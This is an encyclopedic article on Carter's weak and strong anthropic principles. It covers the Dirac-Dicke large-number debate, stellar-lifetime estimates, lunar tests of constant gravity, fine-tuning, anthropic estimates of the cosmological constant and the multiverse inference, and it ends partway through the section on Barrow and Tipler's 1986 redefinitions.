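# Brandon Carter's Weak and Strong Anthropic Principles

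## The large-number coincidences and Carter's weak anthropic principle

The anthropic principle is the idea that the conditions necessary for our presence as observers restrict what we can expect to observe. Brandon Carter, an Australian-born physicist then at Cambridge, introduced the term in September 1973 at a symposium in Kraków for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. He distinguished a weak version, which concerns where and when observers exist in the universe, from a strong version, which concerns the fundamental parameters of the universe. He arrived at both while trying to explain some rough agreements between very large numbers in physics and astronomy. The weak version accounts for the best known of these agreements, which is that the age of the universe, in suitable units, is close to a simple power of the number that measures the strength of gravity.

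Carter's *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, the text of his Kraków talk, presented the idea as a reaction against "exaggerated subservience" to the Copernican principle, the rule that we should not assume without reason that we occupy a privileged central position. He accepted this rule but rejected a stronger doctrine that had grown out of it, that our situation cannot be privileged in any sense. Its extreme form was the "perfect cosmological principle" of Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, who held in 1948 that the universe looks much the same at every place and time, and who built the steady state theory on that premise. Carter considered the stronger doctrine untenable once one grants that observers need particular temperatures and chemistry, and that the universe evolves and varies from place to place. Observers then exist only in some places and at some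 times, and because evidence can be gathered only where there are observers, what they see is a biased sample of the whole. This kind of bias is now called an observation selection effect.

### From Bondi's list to the Kraków talk

The size of a time in years or a mass in kilograms depends on human conventions, so it has no physical significance alone. Carter worked in Planck units, which set the gravitational constant G, the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal to one, so that every mass, length and time becomes a pure number. The unit of mass is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms and the unit of time about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. In these units, the proton mass, mₚ, is about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Its square, roughly 10⁻³⁸, is the gravitational coupling constant, which measures the strength of gravity between two protons just as the fine structure constant, 1/137, measures the strength of the electric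 force between them.

Carter's interest began with Bondi's textbook *Cosmology*, which listed three large-number coincidences as support for various unorthodox theories. One is that stars of every kind have masses within a power of ten or two of mₚ⁻². Another is that the expansion rate of the universe is within a few powers of ten of mₚ³. Since the age of the universe is roughly the inverse of that rate, the age is near mₚ⁻³. (The remaining coincidence, between the density of matter and the expansion rate, belongs with the strong principle.)

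Carter (1967), in *The significance of numerical coincidences in nature*, derived the masses and luminosities of stars from six constants of microphysics. Of the six, only the gravitational coupling constant differed enormously from one, and he showed that most of the large numbers of astrophysics are powers of it. The paper, a stencilled preprint that he never published in a journal, promised a second part that would explain the age coincidence by conventional physics. Ellis (2018), in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, points out that the preprint contained no explicit anthropic argument. Carter supplied one in a less widely circulated preprint of 1968.

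The promised second part became a 13-page lecture, which Carter gave at Princeton on 21 February 1970 at a meeting organised by the physicist John Wheeler. In the unpublished text, quoted in Bettini's *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, Carter sorted the coincidences into three categories. Those in the first follow from known physics without reference to observers. Those in the second have a straightforward explanation, but it requires "subjective and probabilistic considerations" about our own position. Those in the third depend on the values of the constants themselves and could have been predicted only as preconditions for the existence of observers. C. B. Collins and Stephen Hawking referred to these ideas in a 1973 paper, and at Kraków Wheeler asked Carter to put something on the record. In the resulting talk, published in the symposium proceedings in 1974, Carter called the second category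 the weak anthropic principle and the third the strong anthropic principle.

### Dirac's inference and Dicke's reply

The physicist Paul Dirac had discussed the age coincidence in 1937, when he compared two ratios. The electric attraction between a proton and an electron is about 10⁴⁰ times as strong as their gravitational attraction. The age of the universe is also about 10⁴⁰ times as long as light takes to cross an electron, if the electron's size is taken to be the "classical radius" of older theory. In ordinary physics, the ratio of forces is constant, while the ratio of times grows as the universe ages. The two could therefore agree only during one era, and it would be luck that we live in it.

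Dirac rejected luck as the explanation and proposed that numbers of this size must stand in simple relations that hold at all times, which he later called the Large Numbers Hypothesis. As Jim Peebles explains in *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016), if the ratio of forces must grow in proportion to the age t, and the properties of atoms stay constant, then gravity must weaken, with G falling in proportion to 1/t. The cosmological model that Dirac built on this in 1938 made the universe about 700 million years old, younger than the Earth, as the historian Helge Kragh recounts in *Gravitation and the earth sciences* (2015). The idea of a changing G outlasted the model. Pascual Jordan turned it into a field theory, and Uzan (2024), in *Fundamental constants*, traces a line of later gravitational theories back to it.

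Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, answered Dirac in 1961. He argued that the age at which we observe the universe is "limited by the criteria for the possible existence of physicists" rather than chosen at random from a wide range. Physicists consist largely of carbon, oxygen and other elements that stars make, so some stars must already have burned out and scattered their products. Physicists also need a steady supply of energy, so other stars must still be burning. The longest time a star can burn nuclear fuel therefore sets an upper bound on the age, as *Cosmological consequences of Quantum Gravity proposals* (2018) summarises the argument. Together, the two limits imply that we observe the universe when it is about as old as an ordinary star can get. If that lifetime satisfies Dirac's relation, the relation will hold whenever observers exist, and gravity need not change.

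Dirac kept his own assumption because it "allows the possibility of eternal life", as Carter (2004) quotes him in *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*. That is a preference about the future and does not answer Dicke's point about the evidence. Dicke had shown that the coincidence is no evidence that gravity varies, but he had not shown that gravity is constant. In the same year that he made this argument, he and Carl Brans proposed a theory in which gravity varies.

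### How long a star lives

Dicke's reply depends on deriving a stellar lifetime near mₚ⁻³ from stellar physics alone, without appealing to cosmology. Carter's estimate of this lifetime starts from the star's mass.

Take a ball of N protons and as many electrons, with n protons in each unit of volume, whose heat holds it up against its own gravity. Its temperature T (also a pure number in these units) must be comparable with the gravitational energy of one proton, Mmₚ/R. Since the mass M is Nmₚ and the radius R is about (N/n)^(1/3), this gives

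T ≈ N^(2/3) mₚ² n^(1/3).

Light inside the ball exerts a pressure of about T⁴, and the gas a pressure of about nT. These are equal when T³ ≈ n. Substituting this into the formula cancels the density and gives N ≈ mₚ⁻³, so M ≈ mₚ⁻², a little under twice the mass of the Sun. In a much heavier ball, the pressure of light dominates and makes it unstable, so a contracting cloud keeps breaking up or losing matter until its pieces approach this mass. Carter cited calculations that put the upper limit at about 40 times mₚ⁻². At around a hundredth of mₚ⁻², the electrons resist further squeezing before the centre is hot enough to burn hydrogen, so stars exist only between these two limits.

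The luminosity L depends on how easily light gets out. In a bright star the main obstacle is Thomson scattering, the deflection of light by free electrons. Each electron presents a target area of about (e²/mₑ)², where e² is the fine structure constant and mₑ the electron's mass. The outward flow of light pushes on the electrons, and the electrons pull the protons along with them. Where light provides most of the support, this push, L(e²/mₑ)²/R², has to balance the weight of a proton, Mmₚ/R². The radius cancels:

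L ≈ M mₚ mₑ² / e⁴.

Burning hydrogen releases a little under one hundredth of its mass as energy. The lifetime is the available energy divided by the luminosity:

t ≈ 0.01 M/L ≈ 0.01 (e²mₚ/mₑ)² × mₚ⁻³.

The proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, so the bracket is 1,836/137, or 13.4, and its square is 180. Multiplying this by 0.01 gives about 2, a factor that is negligible in an estimate of this sort. This leaves t ≈ mₚ⁻³, which is Bondi's coincidence.

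Without the factor of 0.01, a star's lifetime is e⁴/(mₚmₑ²), which is exactly the age given by setting Dirac's two ratios equal. Martin Rees points out in *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology* that a star's lifetime exceeds the time light takes to cross an electron by a factor that contains Dirac's large number. Stars are both long-lived and massive because gravity is weak.

The estimated stellar lifetime, mₚ⁻³, is shorter than the age of the universe by between three and four powers of ten. It is about 2 × 10⁵⁷ Planck times, or some four million years, whereas the universe is 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times old, or 13.8 billion years. The gap does not show in Carter's 1974 text because he rounded mₚ² to 10⁻⁴⁰, which raises mₚ⁻³ to 10⁶⁰. Most of the gap arises because the luminosity formula describes a star supported by radiation pressure alone. In a star with a mass near mₚ⁻², gas pressure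 provides most of the support, and the star is much dimmer. The 1967 preprint allowed for this with a factor of 10⁻³ in the luminosity, which the later talk dropped. Restoring it lengthens the lifetime to about 4 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times, or around seven billion years.

An argument of this kind cannot date the universe precisely, but it can pick out the right power of mₚ. An age of mₚ⁻² would be about a hundred-thousandth of a second, and an age of mₚ⁻⁴ about 5 × 10²⁵ years, so even an estimate that is wrong by a few powers of ten identifies the correct power of mₚ. The coincidence that impressed Dirac was no more precise, since his two ratios differ by a factor of about twenty on modern figures. The same tolerance helps with a weakness in Dicke's upper bound, which is that the smallest red stars burn for trillions of years. Carter could say only that the distant future will have relatively few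 stars, most of them feeble. But even an observer living beside one of them ten trillion years from now would measure an age of the universe within about three powers of ten of today's.

### The weak principle as an explanation

Carter drew a general rule from Dicke's argument. His weak anthropic principle is that we must take into account that "our location in the universe is necessarily privileged", at least so far as to be "compatible with our existence as observers". Ellis notes that location here means time as well as place. The rule concerns how we compare a theory with observation and adds nothing to physics. It requires us to ask what the theory implies for the places and times at which observers can exist, instead of treating our own position as a random draw from all of space and time.

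The coincidence about stellar masses can be explained without the weak anthropic principle. Jordan had concluded from this coincidence that matter must come into being directly in the form of stars, with cosmology setting an upper limit on their size. Ordinary theory makes this unnecessary, because pressure and gravity fix the masses of stars in the way just described, even in a galaxy where nothing has ever lived. An astronomer could derive the result without knowing when or where the observation took place. No law of physics, however, singles out 10⁶¹ Planck times as the age of the universe, so deriving the observed age from the lifetime of a star requires the further premise that observers depend on stars.

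Carter held that a prediction from the weak principle can amount to "a complete physical explanation", even though it relies on a premise about ourselves. On the standard theory the universe passes through one age after another, and there is no further fact about why it "has" its present age rather than some other. The question was why we find ourselves at this age. Stellar physics and our dependence on stars explain this without postulating anything, because the earlier and later times at which we could not have existed are parts of the same universe. The argument does not imply that observers cause the universe to be old.

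Predictions about the constants of nature are different because, as far as anyone has observed, each constant has the same value everywhere. Showing that life requires that value does not rule out that a deeper theory will explain it. Carter therefore held that even a rigorous prediction from the strong principle would not fully satisfy a physicist unless one also supposed an ensemble of universes.

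Carter's case against the unorthodox theories rests on what the ordinary theory could have predicted. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) argued that if astronomers had understood stars earlier, they could have worked out the rough expansion rate of the universe before Edwin Hubble discovered it. They would have needed only the assumption that gravity is constant, the theory of stars and the knowledge that they lived beside one. An observation that the ordinary theory predicts is hardly a reason to abandon it.

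### Life that does not need stars

Dicke assumed that observers need stars, but nobody knows whether all of them do. Life with a quite different basis might exist long before the first stars or long after the last, and Dicke's limits on the age of the universe would then seem not to hold. Carter conceded that such life was possible. He wrote that our inability to imagine how it would work is no argument against its existence, particularly as we do not yet understand all the essential mechanisms in our own case.

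He answered that other life makes no difference to the dispute with Dirac, even if it is more common than ours. We know that we live on a planet beside a star, and this is one of the conditions under which we made the observation. Given those conditions, we should expect the age of the universe to be what we find.

Carter also considered the objection that our dependence on stars should count as part of the evidence, not as a condition. If most observers live in some other way, then under constant gravity it is improbable that an observer would depend on a star and find the universe about as old as stars become. It is just as improbable under Dirac's theory, in which gravity weakens, because we would be an exceptional case there too, so the evidence favours neither side. A critic could still claim that weakening gravity somehow raises the proportion of observers who depend on stars, but the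 opposite claim is equally plausible because we have no idea what the other observers are like.

This seems right as a reply to Dirac, who needed the coincidence to favour his theory over its rival. But if most observers do live without stars, the weak principle explains why beings like us see the age we do without predicting what a typical observer sees. There is also a limit to how much one can take as given. Someone who took every known fact about our situation for granted could infer nothing from those facts about the rest of the universe, a position that Carter later called the "autocentric principle" and rejected as sterile. His own argument avoids this problem because the fact that we live beside a star does not by itself fix the age of the universe, and he needs the theory of stars to connect the two.

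### The measured constancy of gravity

If G falls as 1/t, as Dirac proposed, it loses a fraction 1/t of its value each year, where t is the age of the universe in years. *Gravity as a Key Problem of the Millenium* gives the rate as 5 parts in 10¹¹ a year for a universe 20 billion years old. For the present figure of 13.8 billion years, it is about 7 parts in 10¹¹. In Dirac's full 1938 model, the rate would be about three times as high. Carter had rejected Dirac's argument before measurement settled the question. When a member of the Kraków audience asked why anything in nature should be constant, he replied that the evidence on gravity was "less conclusive" than for other constants, and that a small variation remained possible.

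The best test comes from timing laser pulses that observatories have bounced off reflectors on the Moon since 1969. If gravity weakened at Dirac's rate, the Moon's orbit would widen by nearly three centimetres a year on top of the drift that tides cause. Biskupek and colleagues, in *Benefit of New High-Precision LLR Data for the Determination of Relativistic Parameters* (2020), found a yearly fractional change in G of (−5.0 ± 9.6) × 10⁻¹⁵, which is consistent with no change. Dirac's rate is more than 7,000 times the uncertainty. *NovaMoon* (2026), a proposal for a reference station on the Moon, still cites this result as the tightest limit, ahead of those from planetary orbits and the Messenger spacecraft at Mercury, where uncertainty about the Sun's loss of mass complicates the measurement.

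With G constant to this degree, Dirac's two ratios agree only for a limited era, as he feared. Dicke's selection effect explains why we live in that era.

A limit on the present rate of change does not exclude a larger change long ago, but other evidence covers the distant past. Uzan reports that G can have changed by no more than about 20 per cent since the first minutes after the big bang, based on the amounts of light elements formed then and assuming three kinds of neutrino. Under a strict 1/t law, G would have been some 10¹⁵ times larger then than now. He also reports one claim of a detected change, based on 8,640 days of observations of the Sun's vibrations, but says it needs confirmation. Even if confirmed, it would not support Dirac's hypothesis, because it implies that gravity is growing stronger rather than weaker, at less than a five-hundredth of the rate he predicted.

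The lunar limit should soon tighten. A newly designed reflector that landed in March 2025 returns a much sharper pulse than the Apollo arrays. Bargiacchi, Chandler and colleagues (2026), in *Lunar laser ranging analyses of NGLR-1 data with PEP*, found that 37 individual timings from one German station scattered by only about 40 trillionths of a second, or six millimetres in the distance to the Moon.

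## The strong anthropic principle and the fine-tuning debate

Bondi's remaining coincidence is that the density of matter, in Planck units, is close to the square of the expansion rate. Our dependence on old stars does not explain it, because a universe as old as its stars could still be almost empty or about to collapse. To explain the density, Carter considered the properties of the universe as a whole rather than our position in it. His strong anthropic principle is that the universe, including its basic parameters, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some point in its history.

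The word "must" in the strong principle marks an inference. Lewis and Barnes (2021), in *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"*, compare it with the reasoning of someone who sees frost on the ground and concludes that it must be cold outside. The frost is evidence of the cold, not its cause. Carter made the same point by adapting Descartes to "cogito ergo mundus talis est" ("I think, therefore the world is such as it is"). Collins and Hawking were less careful when they wrote in 1973 that the universe looks alike in all directions "because we are here". According to Kragh (2010), in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, Hawking explained at Kraków that this uniformity and our existence both result from an expansion rate close to the critical one, which divides universes that recollapse from those that expand forever.

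### Why the universe cannot be too curved

Carter's main example concerns the curvature of space. In Planck units, general relativity relates the expansion rate H to the density ρ by

H² = (8π/3)ρ − k/a²,

where a is the scale of the universe, which grows as it expands, and k/a² measures the curvature. If the density is near H², the curvature term cannot be much larger than the density term.

If the curvature is positive, expansion stops when the two terms on the right cancel, and the universe then collapses. The density of matter falls as 1/a³ but the curvature term falls only as 1/a², so curvature grows relative to matter as space expands. For the universe to last as long as a star, roughly mₚ⁻³, its curvature must therefore start out very small.

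Negative curvature speeds up the expansion. Once it dominates, matter flies apart too fast for gravity to gather it, and the slightly denser regions that would have become galaxies stop growing. These regions could not begin to grow until matter outweighed radiation and the gas had cooled enough to escape the pressure of light. The curvature therefore had to be small then too, though how small depends on how uneven the universe was initially.

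Together the two limits put the density near H² today, provided that the ratio of matter to radiation is not vastly higher than its actual value. Carter measured this ratio by η, the number of protons and neutrons per unit volume divided by the cube of the radiation temperature. He noticed that η is close to the square root of mₚ, and thought this coincidence "much more striking and fundamental" than the one he had explained. On modern figures, η is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the square root of mₚ is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

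Carter allowed that a deeper theory might require space to be flat. In 1981 the physicist Alan Guth offered a conventional explanation of near-flatness when he proposed inflation, a brief burst of accelerating expansion in the universe's first instant. The density stays almost constant during inflation while the curvature term falls as 1/a², so almost any initial curvature becomes negligible. Measurements now put the curvature term at zero to within about 0.2 per cent of H². Inflation leads us to expect this result, whereas the observers' requirements alone do not, because stars and galaxies do not need space to be nearly so flat.

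### From prediction to explanation

Kragh uses the ozone layer to show that a sound prediction can be a poor explanation. The layer shields life from ultraviolet light, so we can infer from our existence that the Earth has one, but we need atmospheric chemistry to learn why. Ellis points out that Carter likewise meant the strong principle to yield predictions and made a separate proposal for turning them into explanations.

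Carter's proposal, which he called a "last resort", was the world ensemble, a collection of universes with all conceivable combinations of initial conditions and fundamental constants. Observers can exist only in a subset of these universes, which he called "cognizable". If every universe in this subset has a certain feature, any observer will find it. If only most of them have it, a typical observer will find it, but "most" has no clear meaning in an infinite collection without a probability measure, a rule for how much weight each kind of universe receives.

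Carter tried this out on the weakness of gravity. Energy leaves the heavier ordinary stars mainly as radiation, while in the lighter ones convection, the churning of hot gas, carries much of it outwards. Both kinds exist only because the constants roughly satisfy

mₚ² ≈ (e²)¹² (mₑ/mₚ)⁴.

The left side is about 6 × 10⁻³⁹ and the right side about 2 × 10⁻³⁹. If gravity were considerably stronger, all ordinary stars would be blue and radiative; if it were considerably weaker, all would be red and convective. Carter speculated that planets form only around stars that pass through a strongly convective phase. Strong gravity would then rule out planets and, presumably, observers. If the measure also favours constants near one, most observers will find gravity about as strong as planets permit, which is roughly what we find. The argument needs both assumptions, and Carter admitted that the first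 was highly speculative. The modern account of planets forming in discs of gas and dust does not depend on it.

Carter thought nuclear physics gave stronger examples. The strong force is barely able to bind protons and neutrons into nuclei, and if it were somewhat weaker, hydrogen would be the only element. Such examples, in which life appears possible only within a small part of a constant's conceivable range, became known as fine-tuning. The term does not imply that anyone set the constants.

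### The cosmological constant

The most developed use of the ensemble concerns the cosmological constant, Λ, an energy of empty space that makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Estimates from particle physics exceed its observed value by more than 60 powers of ten. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large Λ could be if observers exist. A large positive Λ drives matter apart before galaxies form, and a large negative one makes the universe collapse too soon. *Qualitative Analysis of Cosmological Models Using Dynamical System Perspective* (2026) gives the upper limit in its simplest form, which is that the energy density of empty space must not exceed the density of matter at the time when galaxies form. Matter was then hundreds of times denser than it is now, so the limit is well above the observed value, but it closes nearly all of the gap between that value and the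 estimates.

In 1997, before astronomers had firmly detected Λ, Hugo Martel, Paul Shapiro and Weinberg went beyond an upper limit and estimated the value a typical observer would measure. As Ellis reports, they concluded that anthropic reasoning could not explain a value much below 0.6 of the critical density. Observations soon gave about 0.7. Ellis says this "almost counts" as a successful anthropic prediction, although Weinberg later judged the observed value a little low.

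Calculations of this kind use Bayes' rule:

P(Λ | observers) ∝ P(observers | Λ) × P(Λ).

The last term, the prior, describes how common each value is in the ensemble. Weinberg assumed it was flat, so that equal ranges of Λ are equally likely. He argued that zero is not a special value, and that any smooth prior is nearly flat over the tiny range that permits galaxies.

Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, estimated the middle term from the share of ordinary matter that ever forms stars. That share peaks at 27 per cent when Λ is about a tenth of the observed value, is 23 per cent in our universe, and drops below 5 per cent only when Λ is more than 100 times the observed value. This slow decline counts against the anthropic explanation. Under a flat prior, values between 100 and 1,000 times ours are 900 times as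 common as values between zero and ours, so most observers live in universes that form stars inefficiently. The median observer measures 539 times our value, and only 0.5 per cent measure one as small as ours.

Sorini and colleagues also compared their result with simulations by two other groups, and the answers vary widely:

| Calculation | How it weights universes | Chance of a Λ no larger than ours |
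|---|---|---|
| Sorini and colleagues | Flat prior on Λ | 0.5% |
| Sorini and colleagues | Flat prior on the energy scale of empty space | 39% |
| Oh and colleagues, 2022 | Flat prior on Λ | 12.9% |
| Barnes and colleagues, 2018 | Flat prior, by mass | 1.9% |
| Barnes and colleagues, 2018 | Flat prior, by causal patch | 86% |

The causal patch is the region from which signals can ever reach a given observer. It shrinks as Λ grows, so counting only the observers inside it favours small values of Λ. Some of the variation comes from astrophysics: Sorini and colleagues did not model black holes explicitly, and energy from black holes might suppress star formation where Λ is large. But the two rows for Barnes and colleagues come from the same simulations and differ only in the measure.

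Dark energy, the general name for whatever drives the universe's accelerating expansion, may not be constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, has found hints that it changes with time. *DESI results* (2025) reports that the second data release strengthened these hints considerably, although *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) points out that a constant still fits the data well.

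Murai and Takahashi (2025), in *Why w ≠ -1?*, fitted such a change into an anthropic account. They combined a negative cosmological constant with the energy of a slowly changing field, and assumed that observers see acceleration begin after an era dominated by matter, as we do. Huang (2026), in *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, objected that this assumes the very coincidence that needs explaining, that matter and dark energy have similar densities today. Huang instead weighted each universe by how long observers could exist in it. With this weighting, an observer finds that matter makes up between a tenth and nine tenths of the total density in about 40 per cent of cases, as it does in our universe.

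Huang found that current data differ from constant dark energy by 2.7 standard deviations, in the direction the model favours. This is suggestive, but physicists usually require five for a discovery. Better data could refute the model's account of dark energy but could not confirm the ensemble, because a single universe containing the same field would look the same.

### Hoyle's carbon resonance

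Physicists often cite a 1953 result as the one case in which anthropic reasoning predicted something unknown. Stars make carbon in two steps. Two helium nuclei form beryllium-8, which survives for about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, and a third helium nucleus must strike it before it breaks up. The astronomer Fred Hoyle calculated that this would produce too little carbon unless the carbon nucleus had an excited state, or resonance, at about 7.68 million electronvolts (MeV), which would make the second step about ten million times faster. Experimenters at the California Institute of Technology looked for the state and found it at 7.68 ± 0.03 MeV.

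Kragh, in *When is a prediction anthropic?*, found no evidence for the popular story that Hoyle reasoned the state must exist because we are made of carbon. Hoyle's early papers argue from the measured proportions of helium, carbon and oxygen in the cosmos and do not mention life. He first connected these energy levels with life in print in 1965, as far as Kragh could find, and others began calling the prediction anthropic only in the 1980s.

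The physicist Lee Smolin has objected that life plays no part in the logic of Hoyle's prediction. His objection applies whatever Hoyle's motives were, and even if life does require the resonance. The prediction rests on the premise that carbon is plentiful, which astronomers can observe directly. Had the experiment failed, physicists would have questioned their theory of stars, and nobody would have concluded that life can do without carbon.

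The resonance could still be an example of fine-tuning, depending on how much its energy could shift without harm to life. In 1989, Mario Livio and colleagues calculated that its energy could rise by 0.06 MeV without upsetting the supply of carbon and oxygen. That is about a fifth of the resonance's height above the combined energy of beryllium and helium, so the fit is not very tight. Heinz Oberhummer and colleagues later varied the underlying nuclear force instead, and found that a change of about 0.5 per cent would leave stars producing carbon or oxygen but not both. Carter cited the case in 2004 as a prototype of strong anthropic reasoning, but conceded that his examples did not directly predict facts "not already well established".

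### Deeper theories, stranger life and unseen universes

If a future theory fixes all the constants, there will be no range of values for observers to select from. Lewis and Barnes answer by citing Bernard Carr and Martin Rees, who wrote in 1979 that it would still be remarkable if the theory's values happened to suit life. That may be so, but it is a different puzzle, and an ensemble of universes with varying constants could not solve it because such a theory would not allow them to vary. String theory, the leading candidate for a unified theory, has so far appeared, however, to permit a vast number of different sets of constants.

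The possibility of unfamiliar life is a more serious problem for the strong principle than for Dicke's argument, which needed only the fact that we depend on a star. The strong principle concerns what any observer needs, so a single kind of life that tolerates other constants would weaken the limits. Lewis and Barnes reply that many of the changes physicists consider would rule out complex structures of any kind, for instance by making the universe collapse within a second or by spreading matter so thinly that particles never meet. This is persuasive for extreme cases but less so for small changes to chemistry or nuclear physics, where *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) argues that we probably could not work out even the rudiments of what would happen. Ellis cites a proposal for a habitable universe with no weak nuclear force, which suggests that changing several things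 at once may allow possibilities that we would miss by changing one constant.

Other universes also seem to be beyond the reach of experiment. Sorini and colleagues answer that an ensemble can still be tested, because it implies a probability for what observers measure, and one can reject it if the value measured in our universe is improbable enough. This works only if the theory fixes the measure, or method of counting, in advance. Changing the measure can move the probability from 1.9 to 86 per cent, so a defender can respond to a bad result by choosing another measure. Inflation does not settle the choice, because it can produce infinitely many universes, each infinite in volume, and there is no agreed way to compare their populations. The problem is not limited to Λ, since *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026) also has to choose a measure to calculate how much dark matter observers should expect.

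### Does fine-tuning support many universes?

At the end of his Kraków talk, Carter suggested that fine-tuning might become evidence for an ensemble of universes. If physicists kept finding strict anthropic limits on the constants but failed to derive their values, they would have reason to take the ensemble seriously, even if they disliked the idea.

The philosopher Ian Hacking questioned this kind of inference in 1987. He compared it to the reasoning of someone who walks into a casino, sees a player roll a double six, and concludes that the player must have been rolling for hours. The chance of that roll was 1 in 36 however many came before it, so it isn't evidence of a long run of earlier rolls. Hacking called this mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy, and argued that people commit it when they infer a long series of earlier universes from the fine-tuning of ours. He exempted Carter's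 ensemble because, if every possible universe exists, it follows by deduction that one like ours does.

In *Fine-Tuning and Multiple Universes* (2000), Roger White argued that the existence of other universes does not make this one any likelier to permit life, because they have no influence on the constants here. A large number of universes does make it likelier that some universe permits life, but we know more specifically that this one does. White applied the same argument to Carter's ensemble.

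White compared our position with that of Jane, a sleeper who wakes only if her partner rolls a double six with two dice. There may be other sleepers, each with a partner. When Jane wakes, she learns nothing about how many there are, because her chance of waking was 1 in 36 regardless of their number. If a double six by anyone would have woken her, waking would be good evidence that many people were rolling. With fifty people rolling, the chance of at least one double six is about 76 per cent. White held that we are like Jane in the first case, because nothing guaranteed that we would exist if some universe permitted life.

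Nick Bostrom replied in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) that only a universe with observers can be anyone's "this universe", so we did not pick ours out before discovering that it permits life. He argued that a correct treatment of the evidence has to allow for this selection effect, and concluded that fine-tuning does favour many universes over a single one whose constants arose by chance. Yoaav Isaacs, John Hawthorne and Jeffrey Sanford Russell supported this conclusion in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (2022). They proved that, in an idealised setting, fine-tuned life is evidence for a multiverse under any rule for updating beliefs that meets a few reasonable conditions.

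Those who side with White must now reject one of the proof's conditions or show that its idealised setting leaves out something important. Even if White is right, selection within the ensemble would still explain why observers find themselves only in universes that permit life, provided physics gave independent grounds for believing in universes with different constants.

### Carter's second thoughts

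By 1983 Carter had grown more cautious, writing that he would not defend the strong principle "with the same degree of conviction" as the weak one. He was unsure whether a unified theory would leave any constants free to vary, or whether unfamiliar forms of life would restrict them as ours does. Even if the principle held, it could yield predictions only by assuming an ensemble of universes that he now called "not particularly plausible". He regarded its applications as more modest work that helps make sense of known facts without predicting new ones.

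Carter also regretted the name "anthropic principle". He suggested "self-selection principle" for the weak version, a phrase he used again in the title of a 1989 paper, and "cognition principle" for the strong one. By 2004 he was describing the weak version as widely accepted and the strong one as controversial, and noted that physicists would not need the strong version if they could derive the constants from a fundamental theory.

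## How Barrow and Tipler's 1986 book changed the two principles

While Carter was growing more cautious, John Barrow, an astronomer at the University of Sussex, and Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, were writing a bolder treatment of his subject. They published it in 1986 as *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. The book has about 700 pages, compared with eight for Carter's talk, and it became the standard reference. Ellis gives 1,740 citations for the book and 226 for the talk. Barrow and Tipler kept Carter's names for the weak and strong principles but redefined both, so each name has had two meanings ever since.

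### What the book contains

According to Bettini, Barrow and Tipler said they were originally motivated by the belief that Carter's 1967 preprint should be published. They drew particular attention to one of its coincidences, that a neutron is heavier than a proton by roughly twice the mass of an electron. This small difference helped determine how many neutrons were left when the first nuclei formed, and so how much hydrogen remained instead of becoming helium.

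Much of the book extends Carter's method of deriving the properties of stars from the constants of microphysics. Barrow and Tipler applied it to atoms, planets, black holes and galaxies before turning to the chemistry of water, carbon and nitrogen. They also explained why a universe with life has to be enormous. Stars need billions of years to make carbon, and a universe that has expanded for billions of years is billions of light years across. A universe the size of a galaxy would hold enough matter for 100 billion suns, but it would be less than a year old. Lewis and Barnes severely criticize the book's definitions but call its account of the physics brilliant. The reviewer for *Nature* called the book "practically a universal education in the history of modern science".

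Other chapters go well beyond physics, with a long history of the argument from design, a case against intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy and a forecast of life's distant future. Barrow and Tipler warned readers not to infer the pair's beliefs from any of this. They wrote that scientists often suggest mutually exclusive explanations and use observation to decide between them.

### The weak principle and the constants

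| Principle | Carter | Barrow and Tipler |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Our location is privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers. | Two requirements restrict the observed values of all physical and cosmological quantities: there must be sites where carbon-based life can evolve, and the universe must be old enough for this to have happened. |
| Strong | The universe, including its fundamental parameters, must be such as to admit observers at some stage. | The universe must have the properties that allow life to develop at some stage. |
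| Participatory | None | Observers are necessary to bring the universe into being. |
| Final | None | Intelligent information-processing must arise and, once it has arisen, will never die out. |

Barrow and Tipler's weak principle covers the constants of nature as well as our place and time, so Lewis and Barnes describe it as a combination of Carter's two principles. Barrow and Tipler widened it partly because of a 1955 argument by the cosmologist Gerald Whitrow. He held that without the special properties of physics in three dimensions, nobody could exist to ask why space has three. Space has the same number of dimensions everywhere, so his argument does not depend on our location.

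Barrow and Tipler's new definition of the weak principle also covers arguments from a world ensemble: if there are many universes with different constants, we can find ourselves only in one that permits carbon-based life. Carter had classed this reasoning as strong. A physicist who explains the cosmological constant by an ensemble, as Weinberg did, is therefore using the strong principle in Carter's terms and the weak one in Barrow and Tipler's. Others soon adopted the new usage. In *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, the philosopher Fred Hallberg (1988) classed even Carter's own arguments about gravity and the nuclear force as weak.

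The phrase "carbon-based" is also new. Bostrom, in the chapter *Anthropic Principles* of his 2002 book, objects that observers might be made of something else and that Carter intended no such restriction. Barrow and Tipler had partly answered this by granting that their principle might not limit what other forms of life observe, while pointing out that we are made of carbon and that this limits what we observe. Carter had replied in the same way when he defended Dicke's argument against the objection that some observers might not need stars. The reply is sound for our own observations, but it means the principle doesn't cover what other kinds of observer should expect, a question Bostrom wanted it to address.

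### What "must" came to mean

Barrow and Tipler presented their strong principle as Carter's own. Carter had used "must" to mark an inference, but they took it to imply that the laws and constants have to permit life. They offered three interpretations of why that might be so.

Barrow and Tipler wrote that one interpretation of the strong principle is that the universe was designed to produce observers. They called this view religious and said it could be neither proved nor disproved, but noted that some scientists took it seriously. The energy levels of carbon and oxygen had led Hoyle to think that the laws of nuclear physics were "deliberately designed".

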